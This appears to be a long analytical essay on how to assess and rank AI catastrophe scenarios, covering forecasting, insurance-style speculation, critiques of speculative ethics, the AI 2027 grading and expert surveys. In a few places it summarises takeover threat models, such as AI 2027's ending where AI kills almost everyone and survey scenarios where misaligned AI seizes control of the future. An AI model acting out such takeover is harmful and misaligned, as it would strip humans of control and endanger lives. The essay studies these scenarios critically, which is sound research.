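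A good record on other questions does not settle whom to believe about extinction, because skill at predicting elections, for example, may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that exaggerating rare dangers barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

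The figure of a hundred million depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. If both people forecast the same events, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and about a hundred thousand forecasts are enough. If all the questions concern events with probabilities below 1%, the number falls to about a thousand. Researchers could plausibly collect a thousand questions about unlikely coups, wars and financial collapses. The results would show who exaggerates rare political dangers, but not whether the same person judges permanent ones well.

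Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who talks about the future uses probabilities, whether they say so or not. Calling a risk "negligible" is itself a vague estimate. When researchers asked NATO officers what phrases such as "probably" or "little chance" meant, the answers varied widely. Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In December 2021 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, newspaper commentators were making confident and contradictory predictions.

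Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose inconsistencies that might go unnoticed in words. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These three estimates cannot all be right, because the futures with an attack already contribute 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total.

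The reply is a better defence of careful thinking than of any particular estimate, because a good forecast of an invasion gives us little reason to trust an estimate of how likely permanent tyranny is. The Ukraine question was about a single event within about a year, and forecasters had satellite pictures of troops near the border and many earlier invasions to compare it with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind and even recommend them for AI's economic effects.

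But their own advice is uncertain too. They think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether policies should not also make sense if the risk is high. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters seldom say what they assume about future precautions. An asteroid might have almost no chance of killing us only because we would deflect it, so the low probability would be a bad reason to close the deflection programme. Forecasters who estimate the probability of a lasting dictatorship likewise need to say which laws and safeguards they assume.

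For political scenarios, the objection applies to some links much more than others. Coups, wars and failed democracies have happened often enough to give rough reference classes, but permanent rule has never happened. If the historical links in a chain have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and reasonable people put the final link anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the whole chain has a probability between 0.006% and 0.6%. Quoting the midpoint would hide that almost all of the disagreement is about the final link. A government can still use the range if it shows the calculation and checks whether its decision would be the same at both ends.

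### Dark speculation

Estimates also depend on which disasters people have thought of. To address this, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one team write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. Under a federal programme, the government sent them a description of a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta that specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues want permanent institutions to run such exercises regularly for AI, and to ask for probabilities as well as losses. After each round, the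 agency in charge would combine the new estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission another scenario.

They sort possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each new scenario moves something from the unimagined group into the imagined one. To add up the damage, they use a standard formula from insurance:

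X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in a period of length t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. If three catastrophes in a decade cost $5 billion, $20 billion and $2 billion, the total is $27 billion. Nobody knows the number of catastrophes or the losses in advance, but if the size of a loss does not depend on how often they happen, the expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss.

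Suppose four AI disasters have happened in the past 20 years, at an average cost of $10 billion. That is 0.2 a year, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. The writers then describe an attack on the power grid that has never happened, and the underwriters expect it once in 100 years at a cost of $500 billion. This adds $5 billion a year. The paper's "process-knowable risk estimator" adds the observed and imagined losses to give $7 billion a year.

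Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on history and notices imagined dangers only by chance. If the analyst ignores them completely, the estimate is $2 billion, which is $5 billion too low by comparison with their estimator. If the analyst picks up 40% of the imagined risk, the estimate is $4 billion and the gap is $3 billion. In general the gap is

(π − 1) × frequency × average loss

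where π is the share of the imagined risk that the analyst notices, and the frequency and average loss are those the underwriters gave for the imagined events. The gap is never positive, so the analyst who relies on history always comes out too low or exactly right.

This result follows almost directly from Carpenter and colleagues' decision to measure the analyst's error against their own estimator, which may differ from the true risk. If the underwriters had exaggerated the grid attack tenfold, the true total would be $2.5 billion. The analyst who looked only at history would then be wrong by $0.5 billion and the speculative estimate by $4.5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero. That assumption is hard to check for events that have never happened, and they concede that underwriters would get no "reality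 check".

The basic model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently of one another, but a war makes a coup or a financial crisis more likely. The scenarios must not overlap, or the agency will count the same loss twice. For example, a dictatorship that follows a war could appear in both a war scenario and a dictatorship scenario. The average loss must also be finite and measurable. Insurers can price a ruined power grid but not the permanent loss of self-government. The method therefore suits the early events in a scenario much better than the last one.

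Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because terrorists or a misaligned AI could learn from them. The paper suggests keeping some of the work secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check. It also considers the possibility that alarmed writers would describe the end of the world in their scenarios and that underwriters, equally alarmed, would believe them. A single exaggerated estimate could push the total high enough for a regulator to ban a technology, especially in the early rounds, when few other scenarios balance it.

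Carpenter and colleagues think the best protection is to keep the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically. This should help when writers are too attached to their own stories. But the forecasters in Istanbul, many of them professionals, had not written the story about Poland, and their average estimate was still more than three times as high when they read it. A detailed scenario, such as a bomb on one street corner at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday, also has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the chance of all sufficiently similar attacks, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. The agency could guard against both problems by asking a second group of underwriters, who have not seen the story, how likely any attack of that size is.

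## Testing whether a scenario is more than speculation

Some critics of research on existential risk doubt that its scenarios are worth assessing at all, a complaint that predates today's AI. They think its writers invent a future, describe it in detail and then tell governments to prepare for it, although nobody has shown that it could happen.

### The "if" that disappears

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticises a pattern of reasoning among ethicists who debated nanotechnology and human enhancement, and takes a few of his examples from AI. A writer supposes that some technology might become possible, then names a problem it would cause. The writer then drops the "if" and treats the problem as one people have to deal with now, without having given any evidence that the technology is coming.

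One of his examples is the claim that if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change criminal law so that courts can hold them responsible. The claim starts from a possibility but concludes that "we need" a new law, as if the machines were already on their way. A sound version would be that if anyone built such machines, legislators would have to decide who was responsible for what the machines did. That doesn't mean legislators have to decide this year. They would first want to know how likely the machines are and how much warning they would get.

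It is easy to make the same mistake with the dictatorship scenario. If a ruler had an AI that could enforce his constitution for ever, others would have to stop him from switching it on, but this alone does not justify a world agency with the power to inspect every data centre. Such an AI may be impossible to build, or the ruler may not dare to give up control to it.

Nordmann also objects when writers reverse the burden of proof. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI was impossible or thousands of years away as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thinks this argument treats ignorance as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and leaves sceptics to prove that such machines will not be built. He contrasts it with global warming, where the people who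 raised the alarm had to show that the trend was real before anyone discussed what to do.

Bostrom's conclusion has held up. A government that refused to consider the possibility in 2006 would have been badly prepared for what AI can do twenty years later. He asked only that people consider it, which is reasonable even if the possibility is much less likely than not. But Nordmann is right that "nobody can rule it out" is a very weak premise, because it would support preparing for almost anything.

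His other main argument is that ethical attention is scarce, so people who spend it on incredible futures neglect the technologies that are changing the world now. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that the issue of speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have to work without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She thinks people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which need not be the most likely or most current problem. A severe enough harm can be worth preparing for even when it is very improbable.

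Roache's reply is a good answer to the charge of wasted attention, but it does not justify dropping the "if". Someone who decides to spend money on a one-in-a-thousand danger has taken the condition into account, whereas someone who has forgotten it will spend as though the danger were certain. Her principle also requires at least a rough idea of how improbable the harm is, and any such figure is unreliable for the last links of political scenarios.

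### What 81 papers leave out

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's complaint to academic work on AI and existential risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and rejected 78 based on their abstracts and 29 after reading them in full, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

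Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, and treat victories at chess or Go, or high benchmark scores, as signs of general ability. Others define dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, which nobody can observe from outside. Authors often switch from AI to artificial general intelligence mid-argument without defining the second term or explaining how one would develop into the other.

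Writers on AI risk very often calculate dates and probabilities. One philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two others suggest that developers who build on language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures give the people who publish them an authority that the evidence does not support. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection.

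They found the largest gap in what the papers say about society. Hardly any discuss who owns the AI, where its chips come from, or which laws and political conflicts surround it. AI becomes more capable as if nothing outside the laboratory could slow it down. None of the papers starts from the international struggle over chips, a possible financial bubble or the rise of right-wing populism. The few exceptions include work by the philosopher David Thorstad on physical and economic limits to AI's growth, and a paper that compares an uncontrollable AI with companies whose single goal is a return on capital.

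Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed critical authors who publish outside the databases they searched. Their search also ended before the 2025 publication of Forethought's report on coups and Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, which both discuss governments, companies and money at length. The finding is therefore much better evidence about the older literature on uncontrollable machines than about the political scenarios.

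They then conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" and not plausible developments that policymakers need to prioritise. This conclusion is too strong, because an argument that ignores the supply of chips is incomplete, but the catastrophe it describes could still happen.

Their checklist is more useful than the verdict. It tells readers to ask:

- whether the author infers broad abilities from games and benchmarks, or describes machines as if they were people
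- whether the subject changes from AI to AGI along the way, and what would prove that people had lost control
- whether the author expects growth to be steady, accelerating or dependent on events, and treats the catastrophe as something one can calculate
- whether owners, infrastructure and regulation appear in the argument
- whether the author or the author's employer gains from the attention

The three worked scenarios do well on owners and regulation, because they are almost entirely about those subjects, but they do badly on proof. For example, nobody has explained how outsiders would recognise that a dictatorship had become permanent. The question about who gains applies to AI companies, which may profit when people believe their products are powerful enough to end the world. That is a reason to look for other evidence, though the companies could still be right.

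### Staying within a technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a disciplined kind of speculation in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He accepts much of the criticism of speculation. Some people predicted that AI-generated fakes alone would destroy democratic institutions, and others that the internet would inevitably trap everyone among people who agree with them. Both groups reasoned from what the technology could do and forgot that people would respond to it.

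But waiting for the harm to appear can be worse. Lazar thinks early analysis is most needed when a technology is improving rapidly, discoveries reach the public soon after researchers make them, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over which one they get. He argues that AI meets these conditions. A large software company can give its customers a new model in an update, and developers can change how the model behaves before they release it. As an example of early analysis that worked, he cites research on discrimination by algorithms. The harm has so far been smaller than one might have feared, and he credits researchers who showed early on how carelessly built systems would be biased. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows how much harm there would have been without the warnings.

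To limit speculation, he proposes a "technological horizon", which covers the possible worlds we can understand reasonably well from what we know about today's AI and today's society. Both kinds of knowledge are needed, because there are few rules about what a purely imaginary AI can do, and nobody can say how AI would affect a society that has changed beyond recognition.

Even within the horizon, Lazar recommends identifying hazards, meaning features of a technology that make a bad outcome more likely in a given setting, rather than predicting how things will turn out overall. For example, progress on AI agents might stall, or agents might soon match people at everything one can do on a computer, or go far beyond that. We don't know which will happen, but a few large companies control the platforms on which the agents would work, so the agents could concentrate power further. A regulator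 can act on this hazard without accepting any particular forecast for 2040.

It is less clear whether AI that transforms every part of society lies within the horizon. Lazar thinks it does, though he admits that reasonable experts disagree. He sees a real prospect of it arriving within a decade, and expects it to resemble today's systems, come from today's leading companies and enter a world much like the present one. He also considers it more defensible to trace step by step how AI might change existing institutions than to imagine society ten years after the change, which favours scenarios with explicit links between steps.

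His assumption that the world stays much the same fits the early links of a scenario better than the late ones. The table gives a rough judgement of where the links in the three worked scenarios fall at the end of 2026. A link can lie within the horizon and still be unlikely.

| Scenario | Within the horizon | At its edge | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting dictatorship | A few people have much better AI than everyone else; the state uses AI to watch its opponents | Machines that obey one leader replace most soldiers and police | An AI enforces the regime's rules for thousands of years |
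| Great-power war | One state sabotages another's AI project; false reports written by AI inflame a crisis | AI makes it possible to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once | Civilisation never recovers |
| Conflict between owners and workers | Firms hire fewer juniors; income shifts towards the owners of AI | AI and robots do most paid work; governments live on taxes from AI companies | Nobody can ever undo the division |

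For the links at the edge, engineers can at least say what is missing, such as robots that work reliably outside a factory. For the links beyond the horizon, the main uncertainty is no longer about AI, because by the time they happen, a coup, a nuclear war or mass unemployment has already changed the society we know how to reason about.

Looking for hazards still helps with these last links, even though nobody can predict whether a regime would survive for a thousand years. For example, a government system whose instructions no later government can change would make a regime harder to end, and a legislature could ban such systems long before anyone tried to use one to stay in power.

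Timothy Dubber and Lazar make a related complaint that arguments about people losing control of AI are too vague. They describe a more specific danger, military AI agents that carry out cyberattacks without human direction. A reader can ask which armies want such agents, what they could break and how defenders might stop them, whereas "AI escapes human control" offers nothing comparable to investigate. Many political scenarios are just as vague about how a group "takes over", and they improve when the writer specifies which offices, weapons or computers the group has to control.

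### *AI 2027* and what happened next

Scenarios seldom contain predictions precise enough to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to write one that did. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025 and drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. In the final version, AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Many readers missed that the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but thought a later date more likely than not.

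In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the scenario they co-wrote with events. On quantitative measures, AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

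| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over the next American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
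| A company withholds its best model from the public | January 2027 | By April 2026 |

The last row was the clearest case of a development arriving early. The outside scorecard *AI 2027 Tracker* compares Anthropic's Mythos to Agent-2, a fictional model with strong hacking abilities that its developer keeps to itself. Revenue was also ahead of schedule, and one of the forecasters wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that it had moved even further ahead since the grading. Programming scores and company values were behind schedule. AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated the initial effect. The scenario also had one company pulling clearly ahead of the rest, which had not happened by the time of the grading.

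The overall score depends on choices that a reader might not notice. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep it from dominating the score. When they counted every prediction equally, the average pace was 75% instead of about 65%. They also used results from the research organisation METR, which measures the programming tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. By this measure, AI was slightly ahead of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but reached only 66% of the pace on their published graph because the graph contained an error.

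They were grading their own work, and some predictions were easy. As they point out, one passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. The *Tracker* reached a similar result in April 2026. It rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 as emerging and 4 as behind. The other 9 could not yet be tested. These ratings can be summarised favourably, since 87% of the predictions with a clear result were doing well (27 of 31), or unfavourably, since only 26% of all the predictions were confirmed (14 of 53).

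Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. On some measures, though, forecasters expected too much. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed with Kokotajlo's group in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%.

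The forecasters' own dates became later during 2025 and then earlier again. When they became later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo no longer expected it this decade. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predict in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Marcus may still be right about 2027, since AGI is a more demanding milestone than that one.

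Kokotajlo's two colleagues, who have the same evidence, gave medians of January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland's forecast reaches a 10% chance in June 2027 and a 90% chance in October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

At 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would begin between about March and October of that year and end between about April 2028 and March 2029. These dates simply stretch the scenario's calendar from April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would make the dates later.

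### Why early success is weak evidence for the ending

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the race between the United States and China continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading American developer slows down and people keep control. Both begin from roughly the same premises, so every correct prediction about 2025 supports them equally. If an event is 80% likely under both and then happens, their relative odds don't change.

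The early and late links also take different skills to forecast. For the early ones, Kokotajlo and his colleagues could extend existing trends in revenue, computing power and test scores. The later ones include China's theft of a leading model and the American decision whether to slow down, both in 2027. These depend on what a few people choose to do, and there is no trend to extend for such choices.

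A forecast can get many parts right and still fail because of one wrong number. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a recent review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would transform the world. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

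Another commenter notes that some claims in the scenario cannot be graded until something goes badly wrong. A company that says its model is aligned may be right, or the model may not have had a chance to misbehave. In a political scenario, the same problem applies to the loyalty of an automated army and to a promise by the owners of AI to support everyone else.

An early observation is much more informative if the competing scenarios predict different results. For example, the dictatorship scenario depends on the leading company having a large lead. In the February grading the lead was two months at most, which counts against that scenario, though not decisively, since the lead could still widen. Anyone following that scenario would learn more from the gap between the companies than from their scores on programming tests.

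### Warning signs

None of these faults proves that a scenario is wrong, but each shows where a reader should ask for more evidence:

- **Unstated links.** "AI spreads and democracy collapses" skips everything that would have to happen in between.
- **A vanishing "if".** The writer introduces a technology as a possibility and a few pages later treats it as a fact.
- **No stopping points.** Courts, rival companies, foreign governments and frightened officials never get a chance to interrupt the chain, or they all fail for no stated reason.
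- **One actor whose plans always succeed.** The ruler or the AI makes no mistakes, while everyone else is slow, divided or asleep. Workers who lose everything without protest belong here too.
- **An ending that rests on a word.** The scenario explains in detail how a regime gains power and then simply calls it "permanent".
- **No observation that would count against the story.** If rapid progress, slow progress, public protest and public silence all confirm it, then none of them is evidence for it.

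## Ranking risks with the help of scenarios

Even if a scenario passes all of these tests, a funder may do more good by spending the next million dollars on another danger that is worse or easier to reduce. To rank risks, a funder needs to know the expected loss from each one (its probability multiplied by the size of the harm), how much of that loss an action would prevent, and how much other people are already doing. Scenarios are most useful for judging how much an action would prevent, because each link in a scenario is a place where somebody might intervene.

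### An example with two risks

Suppose that one risk has a 20% chance of killing 1 million people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, about 8 billion people. The expected losses are

20% × 1 million = 200,000 deaths

0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million deaths

By this measure extinction ranks first, by a factor of 40. The order changes only if the probability of extinction is below 0.0025% (200,000 ÷ 8 billion), so a rough estimate is enough to rank the risks. For example, the order is the same at both ends of the range found earlier for a chain with a disputed last link, 0.006% to 0.6%.

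The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price concludes, contrary to Nordmann, that people who want to set aside a warning about extinction carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who raise it.

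Price considers the objection that anyone could then win an argument by imagining a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That answer is much weaker for a scenario whose last step has no evidence to support it. The rule also concerns which dangers to take seriously, but a funder still has to decide which ones to spend money on.

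That decision depends on how much the money would reduce each risk. Suppose the same $10 million would remove either 30% of the smaller risk or 0.5% of the risk of extinction. It would avert 60,000 expected deaths if spent on the smaller risk (30% × 200,000) and 40,000 if spent on preventing extinction (0.5% × 8 million). The smaller risk now comes first, although its expected loss is only a fortieth as large. But the 0.5% is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, and extinction would come first again if the true figure were above 0.75%.

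How much others already spend on each risk can also change the ranking. Suppose they spend $100 million a year on the smaller risk and $10 million on extinction, and that each doubling of spending removes 30% of the smaller risk or 0.5% of the risk of extinction. An extra $10 million doubles the spending on extinction, so it still averts 40,000 expected deaths. But the same $10 million raises spending on the smaller risk by only a tenth, which removes about 5% of that risk and averts roughly 10,000 expected deaths.

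Real spending rarely follows such a neat curve. People may neglect a problem because nobody knows what to do about it, and a popular cause may still lack something a new funder could supply. If a government would have paid for the same programme anyway, the funder's money has not prevented any harm.

The example also counts only people alive now. If it included Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, removing even a hundred-millionth of the risk of extinction would save more lives in expectation than the best programme against the smaller risk. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on whether future people are counted.

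A count of deaths also misses a lasting dictatorship that kills nobody, so anyone ranking risks has to judge how bad such a regime would be compared with extinction. Someone who thinks it half as bad would count it as 4 billion deaths, and someone who thinks it a tenth as bad would count it as 800 million. If its probability is 0.1%, the expected losses are 4 million and 800,000. Both are above 200,000, so they can agree on the order even if they still disagree about values.

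One risk can also increase another. Suppose the smaller disaster is a war that would raise the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. This adds 160,000 expected deaths (20% × 0.01% × 8 billion) to the 200,000 that the war causes directly. A programme that removed 30% of the risk of war would then avert 108,000 expected deaths instead of 60,000. The extra 160,000 are already part of the 8 million for extinction, so adding them to the total would count them twice.

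### What 272 experts thought in 2025

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

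For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

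| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that could cause mass harm, for example through deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | 11% |

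The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with them. The order near the top is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) largely overlap.

The order changes when the risks are ranked by how much the safeguards would reduce their probability. The reduction is about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and 7 for power centralisation. A funder looking for the largest reduction might therefore start with the race between developers, even though it is fourth in the table. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

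But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the safeguards, so the experts may have imagined different ones. They also point out that a high probability can fall further than a low one. They did not ask which measures would work or what those would cost, so their study provides probabilities for ranking the risks but does not estimate the effect of spending money.

### Why "catastrophic" is far below existential

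An outcome could reach the study's top level in any of ten areas of harm, for example by killing more than 1 million people or causing at least $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is one in 8,000 of those alive today, and COVID-19 killed several times as many without threatening humanity's future. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of annual world output, and the flash crash of 2010 briefly wiped out ten times that much. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

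An 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation is therefore very different from an 18% chance of permanent tyranny. Saeri and colleagues compare their figures with probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The threshold must explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because the forecasters were also different people.

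The top level also included "authoritarian lock-in", but Saeri and colleagues doubt that it belongs at the same level as 1 million deaths. They suggest that its severity might be closer to that of more than 100 million deaths. A society can recover from losing a million people but might never escape lock-in.

The difference could decide the ranking. Suppose the 18% for power centralisation consists of a 17% chance of harm as bad as 1 million deaths and a 1% chance of a lock-in as bad as 100 million. The lock-in then adds the equivalent of 1 million deaths to the expected loss, and the lesser harm adds 170,000. But the experts gave only one figure for the whole top level, with no separate estimate for a lock-in.

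The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Saeri and colleagues add that an attack may be easier to picture than gradual social change, so the experts may have underrated inequality. Five years is also a short time for most of the class conflict scenario to unfold.

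MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. This is a good reason to act, but it does not help a government decide where to start when 18 risks cross that threshold. The summary's advice on political risks is more specific. It says that guardrails on AI models may do little about concentrated markets or the replacement of workers, so governments may also need competition policy and labour protections.

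### The survey of 2020

In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to take a survey, and 75 answered. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In three of the scenarios, AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

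The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Few researchers found all five scenarios about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 77% of the researchers gave at least one scenario 5% or less. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A funder therefore could not have cited a consensus among the researchers as a reason to divide money equally among the scenarios.

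The survey's estimates also assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure the size of any risk. If AI had a 10% chance of causing one, a scenario with a 12% share would have a probability of 1.2%. The survey's definition included catastrophes that a better use of AI would have prevented. Preventing those may require more AI, while preventing the others may require less, so a funder could not have decided what to do from even an exact share.

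These answers predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. But "other" was the largest category, and most of the scenarios researchers described under it had never appeared in public. Conflict between owners and workers had no entry of its own. A ranking can only compare the risks on its list, and in 2020 the researchers thought much of the danger was missing from the list.

### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

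Other critics share Nordmann's worry about scarce attention, and think any ranking that includes existential risks will neglect the harm AI already does. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) makes this case from the standpoint of medical ethics. It mentions biased decisions in hiring and criminal justice, invented facts in chatbots' answers, threats to privacy, and artists who lose work. In one preliminary study it cites, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender.

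Like Bareis and colleagues, Jecker and colleagues ask who gains from the warnings. Many of the people issuing them run technology companies. Others are longtermists, who think improving the distant future is a key moral priority and may therefore neglect poor and marginalised people today. Jecker and colleagues reply to the longtermists that no one is wronged by never coming to exist. If they are right, anyone ranking risks should leave the 10^16 future people out of the calculation, which puts the two programmes in the example close together again.

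They want people to keep existential risk in view while comparing all the large risks, including nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, and considering how these combine. They argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI because of a danger to humanity while doing little about other dangers that are at least as likely. But they assume that those dangers are at least as likely, and they present no measurements showing that attention to present harms has fallen.

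Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. They reconstructed it as a claim that such talk has four effects, which together cause the distraction. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

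| Claimed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and call for self-regulation | Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks |
| Companies turn the discussion towards the future | There is little evidence of this; Google's chief executive publicly criticised the biased output of its own image generator |
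| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Even if all four effects were real, they would distract people only if attention to one problem reduced attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues cite earlier research in which public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose. They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported but concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

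A few laws are weak evidence either way, because nobody knows what legislators would have passed if they had never heard of extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI because it dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that year, Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk.

They also limit existential risk to extinction, which leaves out most of the political cases, where present and future harms overlap much more. A government that hacks its opponents' phones is harming them now and may also be taking an early step towards lasting dictatorship, so a court that stops the hacking helps with both. Priorities can still conflict later in the chain of events. Money spent on workers who have just lost their jobs can't also fund a campaign to give everyone shares in AI companies.

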